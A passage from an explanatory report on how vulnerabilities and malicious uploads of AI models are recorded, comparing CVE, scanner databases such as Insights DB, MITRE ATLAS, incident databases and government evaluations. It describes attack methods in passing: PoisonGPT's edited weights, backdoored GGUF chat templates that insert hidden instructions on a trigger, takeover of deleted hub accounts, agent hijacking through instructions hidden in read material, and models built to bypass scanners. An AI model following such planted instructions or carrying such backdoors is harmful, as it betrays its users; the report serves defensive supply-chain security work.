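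**Coordination** would be harder because no list shows which products contain which models, so a researcher who wanted to warn the affected companies wouldn't know whom to contact. In 2020, AI researchers usually published attacks without warning anyone, which would conflict with normal practice in software security. Spring and colleagues also worried that researchers might stop sharing their models if they saw a CVE number as a mark against their work.

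**Repair** would benefit most from numbering individual models. A warning about the T-shirt could recommend specific measures, whereas one about gradient descent can offer only general advice. For example, a site that uses the detectors for security could enforce a dress code or switch to infrared cameras, since a pattern that misleads a heat sensor is much harder to make. These measures would not correct the model, so the entries could stay open indefinitely, even though many organisations require staff to fix every flaw with a CVE number within a set time.

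Someone would also have to find the affected models. Spring and colleagues thought simple scans probably couldn't tell which systems used a vulnerable algorithm, so CVE numbers might have no practical effect. A downloaded checkpoint is easier to find because a scanner could compare its hash with a list of affected checkpoints. But the CVE Program doesn't require a hash in its records.

Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation. They concluded that the rules at the time favoured giving gradient descent a CVE number, but several of them and their colleagues at the center thought it belonged in a list of general weaknesses. One such list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), already had an entry for systems that handle adversarial inputs badly. CWE seems the better place for problems that nearly all models share, because developers could look up the general problem there without CVE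 needing an unfixable entry for every model.

### Where CVE's own work on AI stands

The CVE Program has an AI working group, which Keller says was formed in August 2024. According to the CVE Board (2025), the group surveyed its members about which cases they would assign CVE numbers to and got "surprisingly mixed results". It was also still trying to settle basic definitions, such as how a model differs from a system. If specialists disagree this much, two CNAs could easily reach different decisions about the same model.

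Keller says one of the group's early conclusions was that a prompt generally shouldn't receive a CVE number for merely getting past a filter, but can if it exposes personal data or reaches a hidden function. This would exclude most jailbreaks and include the Amazon flaw.

By 1 October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI, on topics such as prompt injection and bugs in how software loads models. Minutes from the CVE Board (2025) record the group's view that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's position is similar. The Board was still discussing whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

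It is unclear whether the group has published a final version since then. The August 2026 rules have no special test for models. AI appears in them only in a rule that a CNA can't base its decision solely on the type of technology, and the list of changes from the previous version doesn't cover weights. According to CWE's *Working Groups (WGs) and Special Interest Groups (SIGs)*, a separate group is working on AI-related gaps in CWE, but CWE describes types of weakness and wouldn't list individual models.

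Much of the CVE Program's recent attention to AI has gone to AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software faster than people can process them, rather than to flaws in models. More than 700 people registered for the program's July forum on the subject, where participants complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and growing backlogs (CVE Program, 2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) quotes a forecast of 70,135 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025. With this much work already, CNAs have little reason to take on a large new category that has no agreed definition.

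The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies apply to assign CVE numbers to flaws they discover. It runs for six months, followed by a review. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a person check each finding, and they should suggest a fix where possible. They can't number a flaw in a product whose maker is already a CNA. For other products, they must wait 72 hours to see whether another CNA assigns a number first. These terms suit flaws in software, and the pilot's description doesn't mention assigning numbers to model weights.

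No CVE record for a public set of weights seems to exist as of October 2026, though it is hard to be certain with such a large register. The nearest case that Spring and colleagues identified is CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Apple's Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". A CVE can therefore describe a flaw whose remedy is a better model. But this record is for an Apple product, and Apple could send customers the new model in an ordinary update, which a publisher can't do for downloaded copies of a public checkpoint.

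### Lists of malicious packages

OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, also includes the kind of deliberate malware that CVE excludes. It has reports of malicious packages, which are bundles of code that attackers upload to sites such as PyPI, the main site for Python packages. An entry gives the site, the package name and the affected versions, and the usual remedy is to remove the package.

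The same format could describe a malicious model reasonably well, with the hub in place of the package site and a commit identifier in place of the version. It isn't clear whether OSV accepts models from hubs such as Hugging Face. OSV organises its entries by package site, so someone would probably have to add each hub as a new source before tools could match a downloaded model to a report. Until then, a tool that checks a project against OSV may find a malicious Python package but miss a malicious model.

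## Scanner databases that flag individual models

Companies that run automated scans of Hugging Face publish the closest thing to a public register of suspect models. Palo Alto Networks, for example, runs Insights DB, which has pages for individual models its scanner has examined. Such databases cover far more models than any collection of advisories, but an entry normally records only what a program matched, and people have probably checked few of the results.

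### How a model gets a flag

A model scanner usually reads a model file without loading it and compares the contents with a set of rules. One rule might match dangerous imports in a pickle file, and another might match a Keras Lambda layer, which can contain arbitrary Python code. If a rule matches, the scanner assigns a threat class, such as code execution on loading, and a rating. The result appears beside the file on the hub, in the scanner company's database, or both.

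According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub runs every file through the antivirus program ClamAV at each commit. A file normally gets a badge that marks it as clean or infected. A missing badge can mean that the scan is still waiting or has failed, so it doesn't show that the file is clean. One unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository. The warning disappears once the owner removes the file, even if an older revision still contains it.

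Outside companies add results to the same pages. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, the company began working with Hugging Face in October 2024, and its scanner, Guardian, now examines the hub's public models. JFrog (2025) announced a similar partnership in March 2025, complaining that existing scanners had a "staggering rate of false positives". JFrog's scanner analyses what any code it finds in a model file does before reporting it as malicious. VirusTotal (2025), which combines the results of many antivirus programs, announced in October 2025 that its findings would also appear on the hub, with links to its public reports.

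In July 2026, Hugging Face's documentation still had pages for Protect AI and JFrog. It had no page for VirusTotal, but neither Hugging Face nor VirusTotal seems to have announced an end to their arrangement.

Agreement between these scanners is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of them share tools and two warnings about one file may come from the same rule. Cisco, which develops ClamAV, has extended it to detect risky code in common model formats, and ClamAV supplies results to both Hugging Face and VirusTotal. VirusTotal has also been adding ModelScan, an open-source tool that Guardian builds on, according to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*.

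### What an entry in Insights DB contains

Insights DB publishes Guardian's findings. Each entry gives the repository's publisher and name, the time of the last scan, and any findings, grouped as deserialization, backdoor or runtime threats. Deserialization means rebuilding a model from a saved file, so deserialization threats act when someone loads the model, while runtime threats act when someone uses it.

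The examples below come from Palo Alto Networks' entries for *ScanMe / Models*, which seems to be a test repository, and *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, one of NVIDIA's own models. ONNX is a format for moving models between software frameworks.

| Heading | Code | Finding | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserialization | PAIT-KERAS-100 | A Keras Lambda layer can execute code on loading | Suspicious |
| Deserialization | PAIT-PYTCH-100 | A PyTorch model executes arbitrary code on loading | Unsafe |
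| Backdoor | PAIT-ONNX-200 | An ONNX model contains an architectural backdoor | Suspicious |
| Runtime | PAIT-TF-301 | A TensorFlow model contains an unsafe operator that acts when the model runs | Unsafe |

The backdoor classes cover changes to a model's architecture, so PoisonGPT's edited weights would not match them.

An entry's address normally contains the publisher, the repository and a full commit identifier, so each revision can have its own result. Some older entries use the branch name `main` instead, such as Palo Alto Networks' entry for *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*, which records a scan from 17 October 2024. If the owner has changed the repository since then, a reader has to work out from the commit history which version was scanned.

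The date of a scan also matters because the detection rules change. In August 2026, Palo Alto Networks' entry *yubidesign / nd* still showed a result from November 2024. By April 2025, Protect AI had launched four new detection modules, including one for architectural backdoors in TensorFlow models. An old scan may have found nothing only because the relevant rule didn't exist yet.

Protect AI's last published official count seems to be from 1 April 2025. By then, Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one flagged model for every 27 repositories. Zhao and colleagues, who reviewed their scanner's results by hand, counted about one malicious model in 7,800. The two projects used different methods and dates, but a gap this large suggests that most flagged models are not malware.

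Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in July 2025, according to Cankurt, and the database is now on Palo Alto Networks' website, still open to the public. The database's entry *cdkkkk / setup*, which has no findings, records a scan from 9 August 2026, so the company was still updating the database a year after the purchase.

Anyone who disagrees with a finding can select the model in Insights DB and report an incorrect threat, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*. The company doesn't seem to publish how often these reports lead to a correction.

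### How to read a flag

Guardian's rules are deliberately cautious. Protect AI treats code execution as "inherently unsafe, regardless of intent", because an attacker can disguise hostile code as something harmless. This makes sense for a company deciding what to block, but it means a flag is better evidence of what a file could do than of what its author intended.

The threat classes differ in how strongly they indicate malicious code. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-PKL-100* covers pickle files with "potentially malicious code" that runs on loading. Protect AI's *PAIT-PKL-101* covers pickle files with suspicious code that the scanner has not conclusively found to be malicious. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT-KERAS-100* states that the scanner found no malicious code in the model, but warns that a Lambda layer could be used to run some.

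Palo Alto Networks' explanation of its backdoor class overstates what a detection shows. *PAIT-ONNX-200* describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output, and says its presence means that "an attacker has modified the architecture". The entry for NVIDIA's GEAR-SONIC has this class but is rated only "Suspicious" and identifies no attacker or trigger. Many ordinary neural networks also have parallel paths, so the scanner may have matched a normal design. Someone who read only the explanation might conclude that an attacker had tampered with NVIDIA's model, which the entry does not establish.

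Researchers sometimes repeat these flags as facts. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Protect AI's count of 352,000 issues as real-world evidence of architectural backdoors, but that count covered every kind of issue, including code in pickle files.

A model labelled "malicious" can also be a demonstration. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for one of its commercial scanners, gives MustEr/gpt2-elite as its example of a malicious model. The model may be only a test, since JFrog's own researchers have used the MustEr account.

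### Where flagged models turn up

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) traced flagged models to the software that uses them. They took 16,977 model names from Insights DB in January 2026. Protect AI had reported 51,700 affected models nine months earlier, and the paper does not explain the difference. Publishers may have deleted some of the models, or the two counts may have included different kinds of finding.

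They searched GitHub for exact matches to each flagged model's name. On Hugging Face, they looked for models that declared a flagged model as their base, and for Spaces (hosted apps) whose code mentioned one.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
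| Further-trained models on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives, with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces, with 10,837 likes |

Most of the packages were container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Four models account for nearly half of the derivatives. YOLO11, a model from the company Ultralytics, has the largest family, with 100 direct descendants. Nguyen and colleagues also found that, of the 3,765 flagged models that named a parent, 57 had a parent that was also flagged.

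The GitHub figures count mentions, and a file can mention a model without loading it. To study real use, Nguyen and colleagues kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files from 817 of the original 5,040 repositories. The search could also miss programs that use a model, because some assemble the model's name as they run. Matching by name also doesn't show whether a program loads the revision that Guardian flagged.

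Nguyen and colleagues then converted the Python files into graphs that show how a model's name moves through a program. A search algorithm looked for structures that recurred across projects and found 809. After removing any that were part of a larger one, they had 195, which they sorted into four types:

- The program passes the name straight to a function that downloads or loads the model.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
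- It passes the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It uses the name only under some condition, such as when no copy is already on the disk.

None of these patterns checked where the model came from or whether the file was intact, for example by comparing a hash. The conditions only determined which model to load or whether to download it.

This result covers only common patterns, so some projects may still make such checks. For each framework, the search kept only the 50 most frequent structures, and a check used in a handful of projects would probably not appear. Nguyen and colleagues also removed most text values from the graphs. A commit identifier is a text value, so the patterns probably couldn't show whether a developer had pinned the model to one revision. The researchers acknowledge that some validation may exist. Even so, the finding is plausible, because Hugging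 Face recommends pinning a revision but doesn't require it.

They also checked whether programs loaded flagged models in a way that could trigger the reported problem. They examined 554 places where a program loads a model and judged 553 to be unsafe. In 533 of these, code in the model file could run on loading:

- 272 used loading functions that, by their account, have no safeguard against this.
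- 261 left out a safeguard that was available, or turned it off.

Separately, 48 places turned on `trust_remote_code`. The remaining 20 unsafe places involved runtime threats in Keras and TensorFlow models.

The near-perfect score is less informative than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if the developer had not set `weights_only`. But this setting has been on by default since PyTorch 2.6, so the same line of code can be safe or unsafe depending on the installed version. The paper's reviewers objected more broadly that the rules for unsafe use resemble those that scanners already apply to models, and that the paper gives no evidence that anyone could exploit the uses it found.

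### Whether "vulnerable" is the right word

Nguyen and colleagues call all 16,977 models vulnerable. The most mentioned, hf-internal-testing/tiny-random-OnnxStableDiffusionPipeline, appears in 976 places in 350 repositories. Judging by its name, it is a very small image generator with random weights. Hugging Face made it for testing software, and developers use it mainly in automatic tests.

The potential harm depends heavily on this model's threat class, which the study does not give. A backdoor in its architecture would do little harm, because nobody relies on the pictures it produces. Hostile code that runs when the model is loaded would be serious, because the computers that run automatic tests often have access to passwords and source code. Since there is no evidence of either, "flagged test model" is the fairest description.

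The most mentioned model not meant for testing is a sentiment classifier, lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 594 places across 449 repositories, and in 82 Spaces. Its Hugging Face model card describes distillation, an ordinary training method in which a small model learns to copy a larger one's answers. Insights DB assigns the model PAIT-PYTCH-100, the class for PyTorch files that execute code when loaded.

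Nguyen and colleagues call the test model and the classifier "confirmed malicious artifacts", but they don't identify a hostile instruction in either model or report any harm from loading one. Elsewhere they write that they treat flags as indicators of risk and not as proof of malicious intent, which fits their evidence much better.

"Vulnerable" is also a poor description of the classifier. A software vulnerability is a flaw that somebody else can exploit, but the contents of a particular pickle file are fixed. The file is malicious if it contains hostile code; otherwise, loading it runs no hostile code, even though the format allows it. The weakness is in programs that load pickle files from a repository whose contents can change. If an attacker took over lxyuan's account and replaced the file, those programs could run the attacker's code even if nobody had changed the programs themselves.

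A more accurate label for the classifier would be "flagged for code execution on loading, with no hostile code identified". Further investigation could start with the list of imports that Hugging Face shows for the classifier's pickle file.

The Spaces figures need similar care because a Space loads its model on a server. Hostile code in the file would run there, not on a visitor's computer, but it might still steal any passwords the Space's owner had stored there or change what visitors see.

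### Why a warning doesn't follow copies

Each flag in Insights DB applies to one revision of one publisher's repository. If someone copies the file to another Hugging Face account, Insights DB doesn't link the copy to the original's entry. Guardian may flag the copy too, but only after scanning it separately. Hugging Face's scans don't cover copies on other websites or on companies' own servers.

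VirusTotal organises its reports by file hash, so it can recognise an exact copy under any name, but not a converted or further-trained one.

Clarifai, another AI platform, offers what seems to be the same sentiment classifier under the name *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments*, without "student" at the end. Someone who looked up this shorter name in Insights DB would not find the original's entry.

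A longer chain leads to Spark NLP's *distilbert base multilingual cased sentiments student pr 1 pipeline xx* (2025), a model converted for a language-processing library. Its references list a Hugging Face model by the user Lyubka. The name of Lyubka's model suggests that it came from lxyuan's classifier, but the references don't include that classifier. To pass a warning along this chain, a tool would need a record that Lyubka started from lxyuan's model and that Spark NLP converted Lyubka's.

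Not every copy of a flagged model should carry the same warning. Converting a pickle file to safetensors leaves out the instructions that could run code. Further training normally produces a newly saved file, so hostile code in the old file would not usually carry over, though it could already have run on the trainer's computer. An architectural backdoor, however, can survive further training because the model keeps the same structure. It can also survive conversion if the new format stores that structure or the copy still uses the altered architecture code.

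Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models fine-tuned from the sentiment classifier. Four had moved to safetensors, and the rest kept PyTorch's older `.bin` format. Hugging Face's scanners had not checked most of the 24, but several had warnings about imports in their pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original vulnerability may have spread to these models. The file format clearly spread, but this doesn't show that any hostile code was present or spread with it.

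The same caution applies to the whole study, in which 43 of the 419 derivatives had flags. Some of the unflagged derivatives may never have been scanned, and some of the 43 may have problems that their parents didn't have, so these numbers don't show what share inherited a problem.

Tools such as pip-audit and GitHub's Dependabot compare a project's software packages with public advisories and warn developers about matches. Nguyen and colleagues argue that equivalent tools for models either don't exist or aren't mature. One project they examined, the automation tool activepieces, names the sentiment classifier in its Hugging Face plugin and distributes that code in container images. The project's developers won't learn of a flag on a web page unless somebody looks up the model.

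One proposal is for the function that downloads a model to warn the user, or require approval, when the model has been flagged. Under the same proposal, databases would publish machine-readable records that other tools can pass on to derivatives, packages and hosted applications.

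## Case collections and community databases of model attacks

Insights DB has pages for thousands of flagged models, but they don't show who uploaded a file or why. Collections that people compile are better at this. Someone submits a case, an editor may review it, and the published entry describes what happened in ordinary language. But most entries describe an event or a method of attack instead of a file, so they are hard to match with a particular download. There are also far fewer of them, because each one takes a person's time.

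### The AI Risk Database

In March 2023 the AI security company Robust Intelligence launched a free website that combined automatic scans with reports from people. The company's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023) describes test results and risk scores for more than 170,000 models from Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. The database was probably the closest of the public sources in design to a catalogue of attacks on named checkpoints.

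Users could search for a model by name, web address or package URL, a standard one-line identifier for software. The package URL could end with a full commit identifier, so a report could refer to a single revision. For each version of a model, the database listed the files in the repository and analysed those in several common formats, including pickle. It also tracked files that appeared in more than one model. The database could have used this to extend a warning about a file in one repository to an exact copy in another, which Insights DB doesn't do.

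The scores covered three kinds of risk. For security, Robust Intelligence tested each model on inputs optimised to make it fail. For fairness, it checked how the model handled inputs representing different groups of people. For operational risk, it tried small accidental changes, such as typing errors or a flipped photograph. It could only test models whose publishers had named a dataset it could find.

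Robust Intelligence graded "on a curve", scoring each model against the others it had tested. A model's score could therefore fall when better models joined the list, even if its own files had not changed. A good score showed that a model was better than its competitors, which were often weak. Half of the image classifiers failed 40% of the deliberate attacks, and half failed 38% of the tests of simple changes such as higher contrast.

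The file scans flagged dozens of repositories for risky functions or dependencies, but a flag alone does not show whether the code is harmful or why it was written. Robust Intelligence investigated the functions that can run commands or code and reported that every case so far seemed harmless or was for demonstration or research, including some demonstrations it had made itself.

Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, ideally with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the problem. Other users then voted on its quality and accuracy. Robust Intelligence added automatically generated reports to start the collection. Reviewing by vote takes little effort, but it needs many participants. A report about an obscure model might get no votes, and a reader can't tell whether that means people doubted it or nobody read it.

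MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, joined the project that August. MITRE (2023) announced an improved, open-source version on GitHub and a long-term plan to host it alongside ATLAS, its collection of attacks on AI systems. Researchers at Indiana University were adding a tool that looks for publicly reported flaws in the GitHub repositories used to create a model.

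Three years later, in August 2026, the database's front page, MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, listed five top reports. The leading report had five votes and said that Falcon-40b-instruct, an open chat model from 2023, was susceptible to a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training). The other four came from Indiana University and had one vote in total.

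All four of the university's reports were titled "Vulnerabilities in Linked Code". They concerned software connected with a model, which may not affect someone who downloads only the weights. Judging by their names, the four models were exercises from online courses, such as drawing butterflies or moving a simulated robot arm. Few companies would consider using them. None of the five reports described a malicious model file or a backdoor.

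It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the database. The front page has a promise of continuous updates but no dates. The top report is old, but reports seem to be ordered by votes, so a popular one could stay there for years even in an active database. Still, five votes is very few for the top report on a site that relies on voting. Before relying on the database, users can check whether it includes a few models from the past year. If it doesn't, a search that finds no reports is weak evidence that a model has no known attacks.

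### What MITRE ATLAS records

ATLAS organises attacks by tactic (the attacker's goal at a given stage) and technique (the method). Its case studies show how real or simulated attackers combined these techniques. The July 2026 release, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), numbers its case studies from CS0000 to CS0067, so there are 68 if MITRE hasn't removed any. The numbering matched the total in September 2025, when MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 33 case studies and the highest number was CS0032. The collection has therefore doubled in less than a year.

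MITRE takes some case studies from outside submissions. Trend Micro submitted CS0028, which describes how the company found more than 1,000 AI models in container registries left open to the internet. About 70% of these registries also let outsiders change their contents. The summary doesn't name any of the models. Trend Micro promoted the entry as the first ATLAS case of its kind. A company that submits its own research has good reason to describe it accurately, since other experts will read it, but it also has reason to make the threat sound important.

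According to MITRE (2024), case studies come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises, in which researchers act as attackers. The data file labels each one "Incident" or "Exercise". Of the 52 numbered CS0016 and above, 39 are exercises and 13 are incidents.

One entry covers PoisonGPT, and another covers the two malicious uploads that ReversingLabs reported in 2025.

| Field | PoisonGPT | Malicious Models on Hugging Face |
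|---|---|---|
| Number | CS0019 | CS0031 |
| Type | Exercise | Incident |
| Actor | Mithril Security researchers | Unknown |
| Target | Hugging Face users | Hugging Face users |
| Reporter | Not given | ReversingLabs |
| Date of event | July 2023 | 2025 |
| Date of entry | 30 October 2023 | 22 April 2025 |
| Revision, file hash or CVE number | No field | No field |

The PoisonGPT entry divides the case into seven steps, from downloading the original model to the possible loss of trust in its makers. According to the entry, the researchers uploaded the altered model under a similar name with one letter missing, which it doesn't give. The only model repository it links to is EleutherAI's, which holds the clean original. A program that collected model links from MITRE's file and treated them as a blocklist would therefore block the original model instead of the altered one.

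The summary of the other entry doesn't name either repository. ATLAS has no field for the names and hashes that ReversingLabs published, so a reader has to follow the link to the ReversingLabs post to find them. The summary also leaves out ReversingLabs' doubt that the models were part of a real campaign, which makes the "Incident" label look more certain than it is.

The ATLAS data file correctly labels PoisonGPT an exercise, but a MITRE page about new techniques in ATLAS includes it among "incidents users or security researchers discovered".

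Several ATLAS entries mention a CVE number, but only in the text or the list of references. The CVEs in recent case studies are for software, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot and an Amazon extension for programmers. One is for Ray, a framework for running AI workloads. Ray's maker disputes the CVE because it considers the lack of a login check a design decision. The researchers who found attackers exploiting Ray say that security tools that look up CVE numbers may not report a disputed one. ATLAS can therefore be useful even for a problem that already has a CVE number.

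### Attack methods on model hubs

At least three more ATLAS case studies concern public models, and all three are exercises. Each explains a danger that a list of bad files would miss, which is a strength of this kind of collection.

In CS0027, a security researcher created Hugging Face accounts that impersonated real organisations. Employees of those organisations assumed the accounts were official and asked to join. The researcher then had full access to any models they uploaded and could have replaced them with malicious versions. A scanner that examined the employees' original files would have found nothing wrong.

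CS0065 describes how researchers at Palo Alto Networks took over the names of deleted Hugging Face accounts. When a model moves to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests for its old name to the new location, so programs that use the old name continue to work. If the original owner's account is later deleted, an attacker can register its name and upload a different model at the old address. Those programs then receive the attacker's version. The researchers tested this on model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft, and ran their own code on the servers that hosted the replacement models.

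CS0064 concerns GGUF, a file format that stores a model's weights together with the chat template that formats its conversations. The researchers altered only the template, so that it added hidden instructions when a trigger appeared. They reported that this worked with 18 models from seven families. The effect resembles a backdoor in the weights, but the weights would be identical to the original's. A hash of the whole file would differ, because the template is part of the file.

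A team could learn from these case studies which mistakes to avoid, but the summaries don't include the names of any repositories to block. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. MITRE uses "Feasible" for a technique that has worked in a research or academic setting, and the data file also contains the grades "Demonstrated" and "Realized". The grades describe how well established a technique is, and a high grade is not evidence that anyone has used it on a particular model. Cunningham (2026) announced a filter for these grades in May 2026.

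ATLAS adds cases too slowly to serve as a warning system. The ReversingLabs entry appeared about three months after Hugging Face removed the models, and the PoisonGPT entry almost four months after the demonstration. The delay was about 11 months for the takeover of deleted accounts, 13 for the altered chat templates and 20 for the impersonated organisations.

Many cases never appear in ATLAS. The July 2026 release has no entry for the fake Privacy Filter or for the upload that halaali198 found on 30 March. The second omission is more surprising, because halaali198 believed the upload was the first real use of a known way to get past scanners, and ATLAS exists to document such methods. MITRE may add both later. Until then, someone who searches ATLAS for either model and finds nothing might wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

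### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. It defines an incident as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Because the harm only has to be alleged, an entry can rest on unproven claims in a news story. The site has a submission queue and a guide for its editors, so there is some human review before an incident gets a number.

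This definition fits a self-driving car hitting someone better than it fits a weakness in a public checkpoint. A research paper might show that an attack on Llama 2 works nearly every time without identifying anyone it harmed. A malicious upload could also fall outside the definition, or be hard to classify, if the hub removed it before anyone loaded it. The database is therefore a poor place to look for most of the research on unmodified models.

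The database numbers incidents and reports separately because one article can cover several incidents, and many articles can cover the same one. ATLAS links to some of the incidents as further reading. For example, its case study on criminals who use stolen passwords to run AI models at other people's expense links to incident 898. These links help readers, but they lead to an event rather than a file.

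The collection's main strength is that it preserves journalism. Report 3206 is a copy of Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), which contains several facts that are in neither Mithril Security's own article nor the ATLAS entry:

- People downloaded PoisonGPT more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled it.
- Its page warned that the publisher was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The page didn't reveal that the model would give a false answer.
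- Mithril Security had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand, but hadn't told the company that it planned to upload the model.

The warning makes the upload less deceptive than Mithril Security's account suggested, though it wouldn't have stopped a program from downloading the model automatically. Huynh, one of the researchers, told Vice that the people who downloaded the model probably knew about the backdoor and wanted to study it. This is plausible with so few downloads, but he had no obvious way to know. He admitted that more coordination with Hugging Face would have been useful.

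Hugging Face agreed with Mithril Security that users need better evidence of where models come from, but described the article as an advertisement. It said its existing procedures limited how far such a model could spread. The 40 or so downloads fit this claim but don't test it properly, because Mithril Security announced the model itself, while a real attacker would have tried to keep it online for longer.

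The article names the false account and the original model but gives no revision or file hash. Someone with an unlabelled copy of PoisonGPT could read all three descriptions and still need to test the model or compare it with EleutherAI's to confirm what they had.

### The AI Vulnerability Database

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, is closer to what someone choosing a model would want, because it covers failures that researchers have measured as well as events that have harmed someone. Its categories of vulnerability include ethical problems and poor performance as well as security, so it can list a biased language model that would be unlikely to get a CVE number.

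AVID describes a general failure in a vulnerability entry and gives each example of it in a separate report, with measurements or a description of what someone observed. One early entry concerns gender bias in BERT's sentence completions. This structure would suit the attack by Zou and colleagues, whose suffixes had different success rates on different models. One entry could describe the attack, and separate reports could give the result for each model.

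A model's name doesn't identify the exact checkpoint, so a report about BERT is only a reason to test a particular revision or descendant. Entries also describe different kinds of problems, so a team that counted AVID entries to compare the security of two models could treat a biased answer as equivalent to stolen passwords.

### Government evaluations of named models

Governments have also begun to publish tests of individual models. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) and V3.1.

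CAISI tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, by hiding malicious instructions in material the agent would read while working. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on the US models tested. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

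CAISI's evaluation measures how often a model misbehaved under certain conditions, whereas an advisory would tell users that a particular file or product has a problem and what to do about it. There is no bad revision to delete or corrected one to install, and a difference in rates between models doesn't show that anyone tampered with the weights. But someone choosing between models can decide how much the rates matter for their use. A high hijacking rate is a serious problem for an agent that can send money, but matters much less for a model that only summarises a company's own documents.

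The results also depend on the comparison. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, and its parent department promotes American technology. That is a good reason to look for independent tests of the same models, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong. An evaluation also may not apply to later releases. Governments choose which models to test, often because they are well known or politically important, and most of the two million models on Hugging Face will never be tested this way.

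### How the sources compare

Insights DB and the AI Risk Database are the only sources below designed to tie a finding to an exact revision. There is much stronger evidence of recent activity for Insights DB, but automatic rules produce its findings. The collections with more human review mostly identify cases by their own numbers, so users need to follow links to the original research to find out which files a case concerns.

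| Source | What it covers | How it identifies a finding | Who reviews it | How current it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Database | Over 170,000 public models at launch | Model name or package URL, which can include a commit identifier | Users, by voting | No dates on the front page in August 2026 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack methods, with 68 case studies | Case number | MITRE | July 2026 release |
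| AI Incident Database | Reports of alleged harm or near harm | Incident and report numbers | Editors | Varies by incident, so check the dates of the reports |
| AVID | Failures of AI systems, including bias and poor performance | Entry number, usually with a model name | AVID's editors | Varies by entry, so check its date |
| CAISI evaluations | Tests of selected models | Model name and version | CAISI | September 2025 for the three DeepSeek models |
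| Insights DB | Scans of Hugging Face models | Repository, usually with a commit identifier | Mostly automatic, though users can report errors | At least one scan from August 2026 |
| Security companies' advisories | Malicious uploads and similar cases | Repository name, often with file hashes | The company's own analysts | Often published within days, with occasional revisions |
| CVE | Flaws in products, mainly software | CVE number, product and affected versions | The organisation that assigns the number | Continuous |

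## How often the lists and scanners are wrong

Scanners often miss malicious models, and they flag harmless ones so often that most flags on public hubs are probably wrong. The most useful recent evidence comes from Ali and Case, who scanned new uploads with their own tool, ModelShield, and compared its results with those of four widely available scanners.

### The ModelShield study

ModelShield records a running model's requests to the operating system and works out which step caused each one. It then compares the sequence of requests with 195 patterns typical of attacks. A single suspicious request usually doesn't count as an attack. Opening a password file, for example, normally counts only if a harmful step follows, such as sending the contents to another computer.

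Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models in spring 2026, of which 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope (a hub run by the Chinese company Alibaba) and 10,000 from the data-science site Kaggle. All 41 malicious models were on Hugging Face, and they describe only two as real-world malware. One was the reverse shell with 108 downloads. The other collected information about the victim's computer, including its list of user accounts, and sent it to outside servers.

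Most of the other 39 look like demonstrations. Of the 41 models, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 35 had no downloads. A single account uploaded nine of them. One model only runs a standard command that creates an empty file. The study is good evidence that 41 models ran code they shouldn't have, but much weaker evidence that all 41 were attacks.

Ali and Case also tested four static scanners, which read a file without running it. They used all five tools on a standard set of files from *PickleBall* (2025), the paper that introduced the restricted loader of the same name. The set has 84 files labelled malicious and 252 labelled harmless.

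| Tool | Caught, of the 41 models on Hugging Face | Missed, of the 84 "malicious" test files | Wrongly flagged, of the 252 harmless test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 5 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 82 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield's 100% is circular, because the 41 models are the ones it found. ModelScan's 29% is a poor estimate of how much ordinary malware it catches. Eleven of the 41 models mention ModelScan in their names, and their makers presumably designed many of them to get past it.

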